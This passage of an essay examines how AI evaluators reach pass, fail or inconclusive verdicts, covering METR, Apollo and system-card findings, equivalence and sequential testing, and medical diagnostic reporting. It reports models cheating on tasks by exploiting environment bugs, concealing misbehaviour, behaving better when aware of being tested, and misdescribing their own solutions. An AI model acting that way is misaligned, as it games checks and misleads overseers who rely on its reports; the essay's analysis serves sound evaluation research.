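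Outsiders will struggle to check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust METR for much of the case.

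A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had crossed a threshold for autonomous research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had supported its verdict on AI research by noting that its measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration. If the threshold is twofold, METR's estimate includes values on both sides of it, and "inconclusive" would be a better description than "not crossed".

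Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the second biological threshold, but complained that nobody had said what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It is unclear whether 20 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the verdict. If nobody sets a cutoff beforehand, a developer can keep reporting modest improvement for a long time.

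When a card summarizes an outside report, it can also leave out the report's stated limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5, tested it on five tasks, and combined the results with other evidence. It wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. The executive summary of Anthropic's card says that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's determination on AI research. Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader of the summary could easily believe that an outside group had checked the threshold.

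### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the *50% time horizon*. METR gives a model software tasks that take a skilled person varying amounts of time, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

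| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The estimates range from less than a third of a 40-hour working week to almost seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

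None of the scoring rules is obviously right. Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work as set, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work that the model may have been unable to do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were the ones that could have distinguished a horizon of 10 hours from one of 100.

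METR published all three estimates, not just the 11.3 hours its standard method gave, and called none of them robust. Repeating the tests would have narrowed the intervals somewhat but would not have settled how to score a model that cheats. METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or instructions that discourage cheating (it noted that the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat).

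METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

That can be consistent, because a person can be unsure whether a building is 80 or 120 metres tall and still be sure that it doesn't reach the clouds. The trend is weaker support, though, because the missing measurement was the one that might have shown a departure from it, and the other scores came from the developer. The non-verdict left METR more uncertain about one number but did not visibly change its conclusion about risk.

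METR also found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had monitored its own internal use of the model and told METR about incidents, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report these overt problems, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

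I find the first half of this argument weaker than the second. Catching clumsy misbehaviour doesn't show that anyone would catch careful misbehaviour, and METR itself says that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR's understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and it says their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

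The measurement problem has continued since that model. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Evaluation awareness after Opus 4.6

Testers have not consistently refused to give a verdict when a model shows evaluation awareness. In May 2026 Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In its summary, Apollo presents that rate as the finding and doesn't mention declining to assess the model. So there seems to be no fixed level of awareness at which evaluators stop giving verdicts. In the Opus 4.6 case, the time needed for better experiments also mattered.

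Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For the system card, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model regarded an audit as a test. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

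In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, since Anthropic had attempted such an estimate for Opus 4.6. A verdict of low risk can stand if awareness makes the model slightly more polite, but if it hides most of the misbehaviour, the audit provides little evidence about ordinary use.

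A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large in at least one setting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

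Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. It used a single environment and the prompt change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the size of the drop may not generalise. Still, the result fits METR's warning well. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, which looked like a big improvement in honesty. Peralice then read some of the runs more closely and found the model misdescribing its own solutions.

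Six days after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the limitations in the alignment section. According to the change log, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and readers should weigh it alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### No worse than the last model

Relative verdicts, which compare one model with another, avoid some of these difficulties. If both models recognise tests equally often, the effect on their results may partly cancel out. Evaluators can also compare models without agreeing on what counts as safe.

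But "we found no evidence of substantially higher risk" doesn't show that any difference is within a stated margin, so it doesn't count as a match. Suppose someone gives version B of the coding agent three deletion tests and finds no evidence that it asks for permission less often than version A. That finding would be true but nearly worthless. Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were surely much better, but its one-line findings don't define "substantially" and would be worded the same if the tests had been that weak.

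The baseline models also change. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, among others. GPT-5.3-Codex had shown a stronger ability to sabotage AI research than its predecessors, and within three months it was a baseline for a newer model. As a result, nobody can tell from the latest comparison how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with the models that Apollo considered probably incapable of catastrophic scheming in 2025. The change in baselines doesn't prove that the risk rose, since a model that is able to sabotage research may not be inclined to, and Apollo had found low rates of sabotage in GPT-5.4.

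A relative verdict is more useful when the evaluator explains why the baseline was acceptable and checks that the reason still holds. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had earlier concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models operating on their own outside human control. It then checked whether the new model was incremental and found no risk-critical changes in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. The model's time horizon was on trend, at about 162 minutes with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

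Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5 and biological weapons. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. This comparison is much more informative than similar scores alone, because a later evaluator knows which weaknesses to check.

Comparing a model with earlier ones can also reveal a specific fault. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct step up. But unlike comparable versions of earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, one early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. The benchmark tested the model's own refusals because OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that normally block such requests.

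SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated configurations, and the updated variant refused every request in that benchmark. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have encountered the fault. Still, SecureBio could tell OpenAI which behaviour had changed, and OpenAI could fix it before releasing the model on 17 November. Apollo reported a reason to distrust its own tests of Opus 4.6 rather than a fault of this kind, and Anthropic could not have fixed that problem by changing a few refusals.

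## How is a verdict with a third outcome computed?

Once an evaluator sets a threshold or a margin, the verdict is fairly simple to compute, and it can be a third outcome besides pass and fail. Apollo's one-line findings had neither a threshold nor a margin.

### The interval rule

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that computes a three-outcome verdict for regression testing, which checks whether a change to a system has made it worse. The evaluator runs an agent many times on the same task and calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

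Bhardwaj's example is an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs and has to reach 85%. For an observed success rate p in n runs, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

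The pass at 200 runs is narrow. With one more failure, the lower end of the interval would be 84.5% and the verdict would be inconclusive. The stricter formula Bhardwaj uses for the formal proofs puts the lower end for the same 180 successes at 84.98%, which is also inconclusive. So an evaluator has to choose both the formula and the threshold before seeing the data.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. But if an agent's true success rate is exactly 85%, the verdict will be inconclusive about 95% of the time, no matter how many runs the evaluator does. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Bhardwaj warns that this assumption fails if the model's provider reuses stored answers or updates the model partway through the test.

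Under Bhardwaj's rule, a test suite fails if any task fails, passes only if every task passes, and is otherwise inconclusive. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of 50 independent tasks will pass all of them only 0.5% of the time. Large suites will therefore often end in "inconclusive" even for good agents, unless the evaluator runs each task many more times.

### "No significant difference" is not a match

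Comparing version B of the coding agent with version A is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Finding no difference in an ordinary significance test isn't enough to report a match, because a test that is too small will usually find no difference even if there is one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups of people whose heart rates do not differ significantly, even though the data can't rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, the largest the paper would treat as negligible.

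The mistake is common in published research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that A and B differ by at least the margin. The evaluator tests two assumptions, that B is worse than A by at least that much and that B is better by at least that much. If the data reject both, the verdict is match. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate, and the two rates don't add up, since the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

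For the coding agent, the margin is five percentage points. If A asks for confirmation in a share a of its runs and B in a share b, with n runs each, the interval for the fall is roughly

(a − b) ± 1.645√(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n).

Version A asks in 90% of its runs in every row below.

| B asks in | Runs per version | 90% interval for the fall, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 200 | −3.1 to 7.1 | Inconclusive |
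| 88% | 2,000 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Match |
| 83% | 200 | 1.4 to 12.6 | Inconclusive |
| 78% | 200 | 6.1 to 17.9 | Drift |

In the first row, B could be three points better than A or seven points worse. With 2,000 runs, the whole interval is above zero, so B does ask less often than A. The verdict is still a match because the fall is below the company's threshold. In the third row, a significance test would detect a fall, but the data show a fall of more than five points only in the last row.

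Reporting a match takes many runs. An evaluator needs about 620 runs per version, by Lakens's formula, for an 80% chance of reporting a match when A and B are identical. If B is really two points worse, the evaluator needs about 1,340. With 200 runs per version, two identical agents would usually get an inconclusive verdict.

Bhardwaj's tool passes a new version if its difference from the old one is not significant and the test had enough runs that it would probably have detected a fall of a chosen size. This rule, which is not an equivalence test, was once a standard way to show that two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream equally well. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the rule is illogical, because the same observed difference can count as equivalent in an imprecise study but not in a precise one.

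The coding agent would run into this problem. Suppose A and B each have 750 runs, and A asks in 90% of them and B in 88%. B passes because the difference is not significant and the test had about a 90% chance of detecting a five-point fall. With the same rates in 2,000 runs each, the verdict becomes inconclusive because the difference is now significant but still smaller than five points. B loses its pass because the evaluator collected more evidence that the fall is small. Equivalence testing gives a match in both cases.

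The tool's rule can also be too harsh. It would fail the version that asks in 83% of 200 runs because the drop is statistically significant and the observed drop exceeds five points, even though the true drop could be less than two points. Applying the tool's own interval rule to the difference between versions would fix both problems.

### Who chooses the margin

Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, insisted that medical and pharmaceutical experts, not the statistician, should set the margin. Tomek and colleagues explain that drug regulators now, by convention, count two drugs as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. AI evaluators don't seem to have a comparable convention, judging by the questions at the NIST workshops.

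Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for choosing a margin set it at the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. This would be a bad rule for a safety evaluation, because a company could get an easier standard by testing less. With 200 runs per version, the margin would be almost nine points.

Another way to avoid choosing a margin is to report the smallest one that the data would support. For B at 88%, this is 7.1 points with 200 runs and 3.6 with 2,000. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this so that the researchers don't pick the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which examines what happens when a new version of an AI model takes over grading, uses the same method but interprets the result more cautiously. The reported margin rules out larger effects, but it doesn't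 establish equivalence, because nobody said beforehand that smaller effects were negligible. One replication could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, and the study calls that result inconclusive.

Evaluators should probably set the acceptable margin for a verdict before they see the results. The smallest supported margin is useful to publish, but an evaluator who sees an upper limit of 7.1 points and then declares eight points acceptable hasn't run a test, because they already knew the result would pass.

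The margin can also apply in only one direction. A company worried about deletions may not mind if B asks more often than A, and so needs only the upper limit of the fall. This is a *non-inferiority* test, and the accurate report is "no more than five points worse than A". The choice of test can change the verdict. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether an AI model can replace a human annotator without lowering the agreement within a panel. The better model passed 98.4% of the time, but only 3.0% of the time when agreement also could not rise by more than the margin, with a setting calibrated for the one-sided test.

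### Stopping when the evidence is enough

Bhardwaj estimates that testing a complex agent built on a frontier model costs $25,000 to $75,000 for 50 tasks with 100 runs each, so evaluators would like to stop as early as they can. But they can't recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stop at the first pass, because each extra check adds another chance that a lucky streak will produce a false pass.

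*Sequential testing* accounts for the repeated looks at the data. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, want all of model evaluation to adopt it, with stopping rules that depend on whether the evaluator is ranking models, selecting one or testing during development. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control and Bhardwaj adapts to agents.

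The test compares two success rates, such as an acceptable 90% and an unacceptable 80%, and keeps a running score that starts at zero. A success is slightly more likely at 90%, so it lowers the score by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so it raises the score by ln 2, or 0.693, which cancels out about six successes.

The evaluator also chooses two error rates, here a 5% chance of failing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% chance of passing one that succeeds 80% of the time. These rates set the scores at which testing stops. The agent passes if its score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and fails if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row are enough for a fail.

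In Wald's test, the evaluator carries on until the score reaches one of the two points, so the test itself has no inconclusive verdict. The third outcome becomes possible when a budget limits the number of runs. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per task for routine checks. An agent that failed twice early on and then succeeded in the other 28 runs would finish with a score of −1.9, which lies between the two points, so the verdict would be inconclusive despite a 93% success rate.

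Bhardwaj expects the test to take 52 runs if the agent's true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. A fixed-size test takes 109, so the savings would be 52% and 69%. However, the paper's formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, so a saving of about half is more realistic.

The measured saving was larger, at 77.6%, because the test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But every agent succeeded in every run, which is the fastest way to pass. No success rate dropped, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tool would detect a drop. Under the zero-failure bound, 22 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 13%.

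Bhardwaj also compared "behavioural fingerprints", which record details such as the tools an agent used, the number of steps and the cost. This method had a reported detection rate of 86% where success rates showed no change. It could be valuable because an agent may start reaching the same result by a slower or riskier route. But Bhardwaj was still preparing the experiments with deliberately planted faults, so it is unclear how many of the detected changes deserved an alarm. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored records, which, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, can't show how a new version behaves.

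The AI Security Institute's free tool, optstop, instead decides when to stop based on the width of a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. In a test described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), sampling could end once the 97% interval was less than five points wide or had stopped shrinking noticeably. Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds very rarely, because one success may be what the evaluator is looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop.

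Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings in what the institute calls shadow mode. The evaluation ran in full, with about 2,000 trials per setting, while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a shorter account for practitioners, recommends starting with finished evaluations or shadow mode before letting the tool stop evaluations early. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so they didn't test the safeguard for rare successes, but Pilditch checked it separately.

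A precise estimate can leave the verdict undecided. An interval from 83% to 87% is narrow enough for optstop to stop, but it contains a threshold of 85%. An evaluator who needs a verdict would have to check for this overlap and perhaps continue testing. The intervals may also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so verdicts based on them would be wrong more often than expected.

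Pilditch used an equivalence test with a two-point margin to check whether stopping early had changed the scores. Three of the nine settings came out undecided. Two of these used pass-or-fail scoring, which provides little information per trial, and both were judged equivalent with a five-point margin. The third compared the most common grade with the average grade, which are not quite the same quantity. Pooling all nine settings put the average effect between −0.2 and 0.3 points. This is good evidence that optstop has little effect on average, but weaker evidence about the three undecided settings.

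### When a mistake costs more than a referral

Unlike these rules, Chow's rule directly accounts for the penalty for a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who treated abstaining as a third option with its own penalty. Under this rule, an automated system should refer a case to a person when the expected penalty for its best answer is higher than the penalty for a referral. In the simplest version, every error has a penalty of 1 and a referral has a penalty of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case of c = 0.2, where the system answers if it is more than 80% sure and abstains otherwise.

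The two errors usually aren't equally harmful. Suppose a missed drift causes 100 hours of repair work, a false report of drift causes 20 hours of delay, and a manual review takes 5 hours. If p is the probability that an update has drifted, reporting a match loses an expected 100p hours and reporting drift loses an expected 20(1 − p) hours. Reporting a match loses the least time if p is below 5%, and reporting drift loses the least if p is above 75%. Between those values, the company should do the manual review.

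For the drift checker from the first section, the probability of drift after an alarm was 47%. Reporting a match would then lose the company 47 hours on average, and reporting drift would lose about 11. A review takes 5 hours, so the update should go to a person. Without an alarm, the probability of drift was 2.4%, so the company can accept the update. With these figures, the checker should never report drift without human review.

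If the two errors waste x and y hours, a referral is never worthwhile when it takes more than xy/(x + y) hours, which is about 17 here. The time counted for a referral should also include the hours lost to the reviewer's mistakes.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out a more basic difficulty. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. An overconfident checker, for example, will refer too few cases.

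The rule is also better suited to making decisions than to publishing verdicts, because users lose different amounts of time to errors and reviews. A company with hourly backups might lose only 10 hours to a missed drift. Accepting the update after the same alarm would then lose it 4.7 hours on average, slightly less than the review would take. An outside evaluator can't know these amounts for every user, so it helps more by publishing the interval or the probability and letting each user do the calculation.

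Bhardwaj's tool takes a simpler approach, in which a pass leads to deployment, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. However, the tool outputs 0 for pass, 1 for fail and 2 for inconclusive, and release systems treat anything other than 0 as a failure, so an inconclusive result blocks the release just as a fail would. A team can configure 2 to produce only a warning, but a hurried team may then let the release through.

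### Checks before any score

All these calculations assume that a valid comparison exists. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, by Peiying Zhu and Sidi Chang, puts checks before the scoring so that the evaluator can refuse to score. The checks address the problem that a system under test helps determine what evidence exists. If version B never accesses the payroll folder, its logs can't show whether it would behave well there, so the absence of trouble shouldn't count as a pass.

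Zhu and Chang tested their method in a simulator. They divided the behaviour of a simulated policy into 24 components, by time period, inventory level and market, and ran it under three levels of demand. This gave 72 combinations to evaluate, each with 15 batches of records. The method takes each combination through up to three steps:

1. The evaluator looks at the fault-free reference records. A batch counts as supported if it contains at least 12 relevant observations, and at least 14 of the 15 batches must be supported. If they aren't, the result is "reference abstain".
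2. The evaluator pairs each reference batch with the matching batch of current records. Both must have at least 12 observations, again in at least 14 of the 15 pairs. If they don't, the result is "runtime abstain".
3. Only then does the evaluator compare the two sets of records and report "detected" or "not detected".

The pairing in the second step matters because a batch can be compared only if its counterpart also has enough data. If 14 reference batches and 14 current batches have enough data, but the gaps are in different places, only 13 pairs can be compared.

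The first check admitted 55 of the 72 combinations and the second removed one more, so a quarter of the combinations received no score. Most of these are probably unverifiable, because the policy rarely visits the states in question and more of the same testing would add little. Some may only be inconclusive, if a longer run would bring the count to 12.

With no faults present, the method produced no false detections in the 20 components it could evaluate, which Zhu and Chang call 0 of 20 false admissions. The formula used for clean test results gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the true rate, below the 20% tolerance they had set beforehand. With so few components, a single false detection would have raised the bound to about 22%, above the tolerance. Counting all 54 remaining combinations of component and demand would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, but they based the verdict on the 20 components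 because results for the same component under different demand are not independent.

These checks ensure that a comparison is possible, but "not detected" can still be weak evidence because the method can miss small faults. Zhu and Chang planted faults that affected different shares of the policy's normal activity. In one series, the method detected none of the 54 faults that affected about 15% of the activity, 37 of those that affected about 50%, and all 54 that affected about 95%.

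The study also shows why an alarm about changed conditions shouldn't count as a fault. A separate detector compared current records, none of which contained a fault, with a reference from the middle level of demand. It raised alarms in 15 of 15 batches at the lowest demand, none of 15 at the middle level, and 14 of 15 at the highest. These 29 alarms were correct, because demand had changed and the reference no longer applied. Treating them as fault reports would give a false alarm rate of 64% (29 of 45 batches).

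In the coding agent's case, programmers might start assigning messier clean-up jobs, which would set off an alarm even if B hadn't changed. The company can't tell from the alarm alone whether B is at fault. To find out, it has to run version A on the new kind of job and compare B's results with A's. Zhu and Chang likewise treat an alarm as a signal to rebuild the reference, but they tested only whether the software did the rebuild. They gave it the original data again, so the experiment could not show that a rebuilt reference restores good verdicts. They warn against copying their thresholds, such as the 12 observations, to other systems, because they developed those thresholds for this one simulator.

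## How do medical test studies report results that are neither positive nor negative?

Zhu and Chang's method gave no score to a quarter of the combinations in their experiment, and anyone measuring the method's accuracy has to decide how to count those combinations. Medical researchers have been working on the same problem since at least the 1980s. In a *diagnostic accuracy study*, they give a new test to a group of people and compare its results with a *reference standard*, the best available way to establish who has the disease, such as a biopsy. They usually report the new test's sensitivity and specificity, and to calculate these they need every result to be positive or negative.

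Many medical test results are neither positive nor negative. A sample may spoil on its way to the laboratory, or a blood level may fall between the normal and abnormal ranges. The easiest solution is to omit these results. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) call this approach "unfortunately common" in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*. Omitting them often makes a test look better than it is, because the people who remain were easy to classify.

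### Why a result is unclear

Shinkins and colleagues start from a classification that Simel and colleagues proposed in 1987:

- *Uninterpretable*: the test did not meet the minimum standard for an adequate test. For example, a cervical smear contains none of the cells the laboratory needs.
- *Intermediate*: the test worked, and its result makes the disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive one would.
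- *Indeterminate*: the test worked, but its result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the disease is exactly as likely as it was before the test.

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) treats indeterminate results as a special case of intermediate ones. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, and "inconclusive" often covers intermediate, indeterminate and uninterpretable results. Among the verdicts used alongside match and mismatch, "unverifiable" is closest to an uninterpretable result, and "inconclusive" is closest to the other two.

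More testing usually resolves an inconclusive verdict on the coding agent but not an unverifiable one. In medicine, the reverse is often true. If skin bacteria have contaminated a urine sample, the doctor can ask for another. But suppose a breathless patient has 300 ng/L of brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone doctors measure to check for heart failure. In one study that Shinkins and colleagues cite, levels below 167 counted against heart failure and levels above 462 pointed to it. A second blood test would probably give about 300 again, because the measurement is sound but both sick and healthy people have levels like that. An evaluator deciding whether to repeat a test therefore needs to know why the result was unclear, since the label alone could mislead.

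The cause of a failed test also determines whether the failure is itself evidence. Accidental contamination reveals nothing about the patient. But Ayad and colleagues found that whether they could interpret an ultrasound image of a heart valve was related to how much calcium the valve contained. Discarding those unreadable images therefore loses information about the valve.

### One table, four answers

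Suppose researchers try a test on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. The test runs properly every time, but 180 of the results are inconclusive.

| Result | Disease | No disease | Likelihood ratio | Probability of disease after this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160 | 40 | 16 | 80% |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 160 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Negative | 20 | 600 | 0.13 | 3% |
| Total | 200 | 800 | | 20% before the test |

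Medical test studies can report results that are neither positive nor negative in a *3-by-2 table*, which adds a middle row for them to the usual 2-by-2 table of test results and states of health. Shinkins and colleagues recommend including only valid results in the table and listing uninterpretable and missing results separately, with their causes.

The sensitivity and specificity depend on what the researchers do with the middle row.

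| Treatment of inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 160 of 180 (89%) | 600 of 640 (94%) |
| Count them as positive | 180 of 200 (90%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Count them as negative | 160 of 200 (80%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Count them as errors | 160 of 200 (80%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |

A clinic that treats inconclusive results as positive gets the higher sensitivity, and one that treats them as negative gets the higher specificity. Leaving these results out of the calculation produces figures within about a point of both, although no clinic could achieve both at once for everyone it tests.

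The inconclusive result is also informative. It occurred in 10% of the people with the disease and 20% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5, and it lowers the probability of disease from 20% to 11%. It would have been strictly indeterminate if 40 of the 200 people with the disease had received it. A patient with an inconclusive result still has more than three times the risk of a patient with a negative one, so a doctor shouldn't treat the two alike.

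Shinkins and colleagues reanalysed results from Blick and colleagues, who had used CT scans of the urinary tract to look for bladder cancer. Of 148 people with cancer, 130 had positive scans, 10 had inconclusive scans and 8 had negative scans. Of 599 people without cancer, 1 had a positive scan, 101 had inconclusive scans and 497 had negative scans. Leaving out the inconclusive scans makes the test look very accurate, with a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of nearly 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%.

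Doctors would still have to examine the bladders of people with inconclusive scans, because missing a cancer is so dangerous. Shinkins and colleagues therefore counted those scans as positive. The sensitivity barely changed, but the specificity fell to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%. A hospital that had planned to examine only the 131 people with positive scans would have had to examine 242.

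Researchers can instead leave out the inconclusive results and add a figure that reveals the omission. One is the *test yield*, the share of results that were clearly positive or negative, which was 85% for the bladder scans. Another is the share of all results that were correct, which was 84% for these scans, or 99% with the inconclusive ones left out. Shinkins and colleagues worry that readers will skip these unfamiliar figures and look only at sensitivity and specificity.

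### Counting every unclear result as an error

In the *intention to diagnose* method (the last row of the table above), researchers count an unclear result as a false negative if the person has the disease and as a false positive if they don't. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend this conservative method to avoid overstating a test's accuracy.

Intention to diagnose made a large difference when Schuetz and colleagues applied it to 26 studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) later reanalyzed the studies in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*. Sensitivity was 98% and specificity 87% when they excluded the unreadable scans, compared with 92% and 76% under intention to diagnose.

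Ma and colleagues argue that these lower figures are the biased ones. They simulated thousands of sets of studies of a test whose true accuracy they had chosen, then removed some of the results. In one scenario they removed 10% of the results for sick people and 20% of those for healthy people, the same rates as in the table of 1,000 people. Leaving out the people with missing results gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity. Intention to diagnose underestimated the sensitivity by 12% of its true value and the specificity by 22%.

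Leaving results out still caused some bias. It removed more healthy people than sick people, so the disease looked about 10% more common than it was, and the positive predictive value came out 3% too high. Ma and colleagues corrected this with a statistical model that estimates accuracy and disease frequency together.

The simulations cover only cases that meet an assumption statisticians call *missing at random*. Here it means that, among people with the same disease status, the chance of getting no result doesn't depend on what the result would have been. A spoiled sample may well meet this assumption, but a borderline blood level can't, because its value is the reason the result is inconclusive. Ma and colleagues accept that the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict if the assumption fails.

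It is doubtful for the heart scans. Calcium in the arteries can make a scan unreadable, and doctors who interpreted such a scan anyway would probably make more mistakes than usual. If so, the true figures are below 98% and 87%, but not necessarily as low as 92% and 76%.

The dispute is partly about what "accuracy" should mean. If 160 of 200 sick people received a correct positive result, the test correctly identified 80% of them. That figure is too low only as an estimate of how the test would perform if it always gave an answer. Patients deciding whether to have the test might care more about the 80%, while engineers who expect to fix the cause of the failures might care more about the 89%.

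A doctor also couldn't achieve both intention-to-diagnose figures at once. Getting a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% would require treating the same inconclusive result as negative in sick people and positive in healthy people. The method gives the worst case for each figure separately, which is useful as a limit but doesn't predict what will happen in a clinic.

### What STARD asks researchers to disclose

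STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of medical tests. It first appeared in 2003, and Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, updated it to 30 items. Several of them concern unclear results. Researchers should state:

- how they handled indeterminate results, both of the new test and of the reference standard;
- how they handled missing data, which is a separate item;
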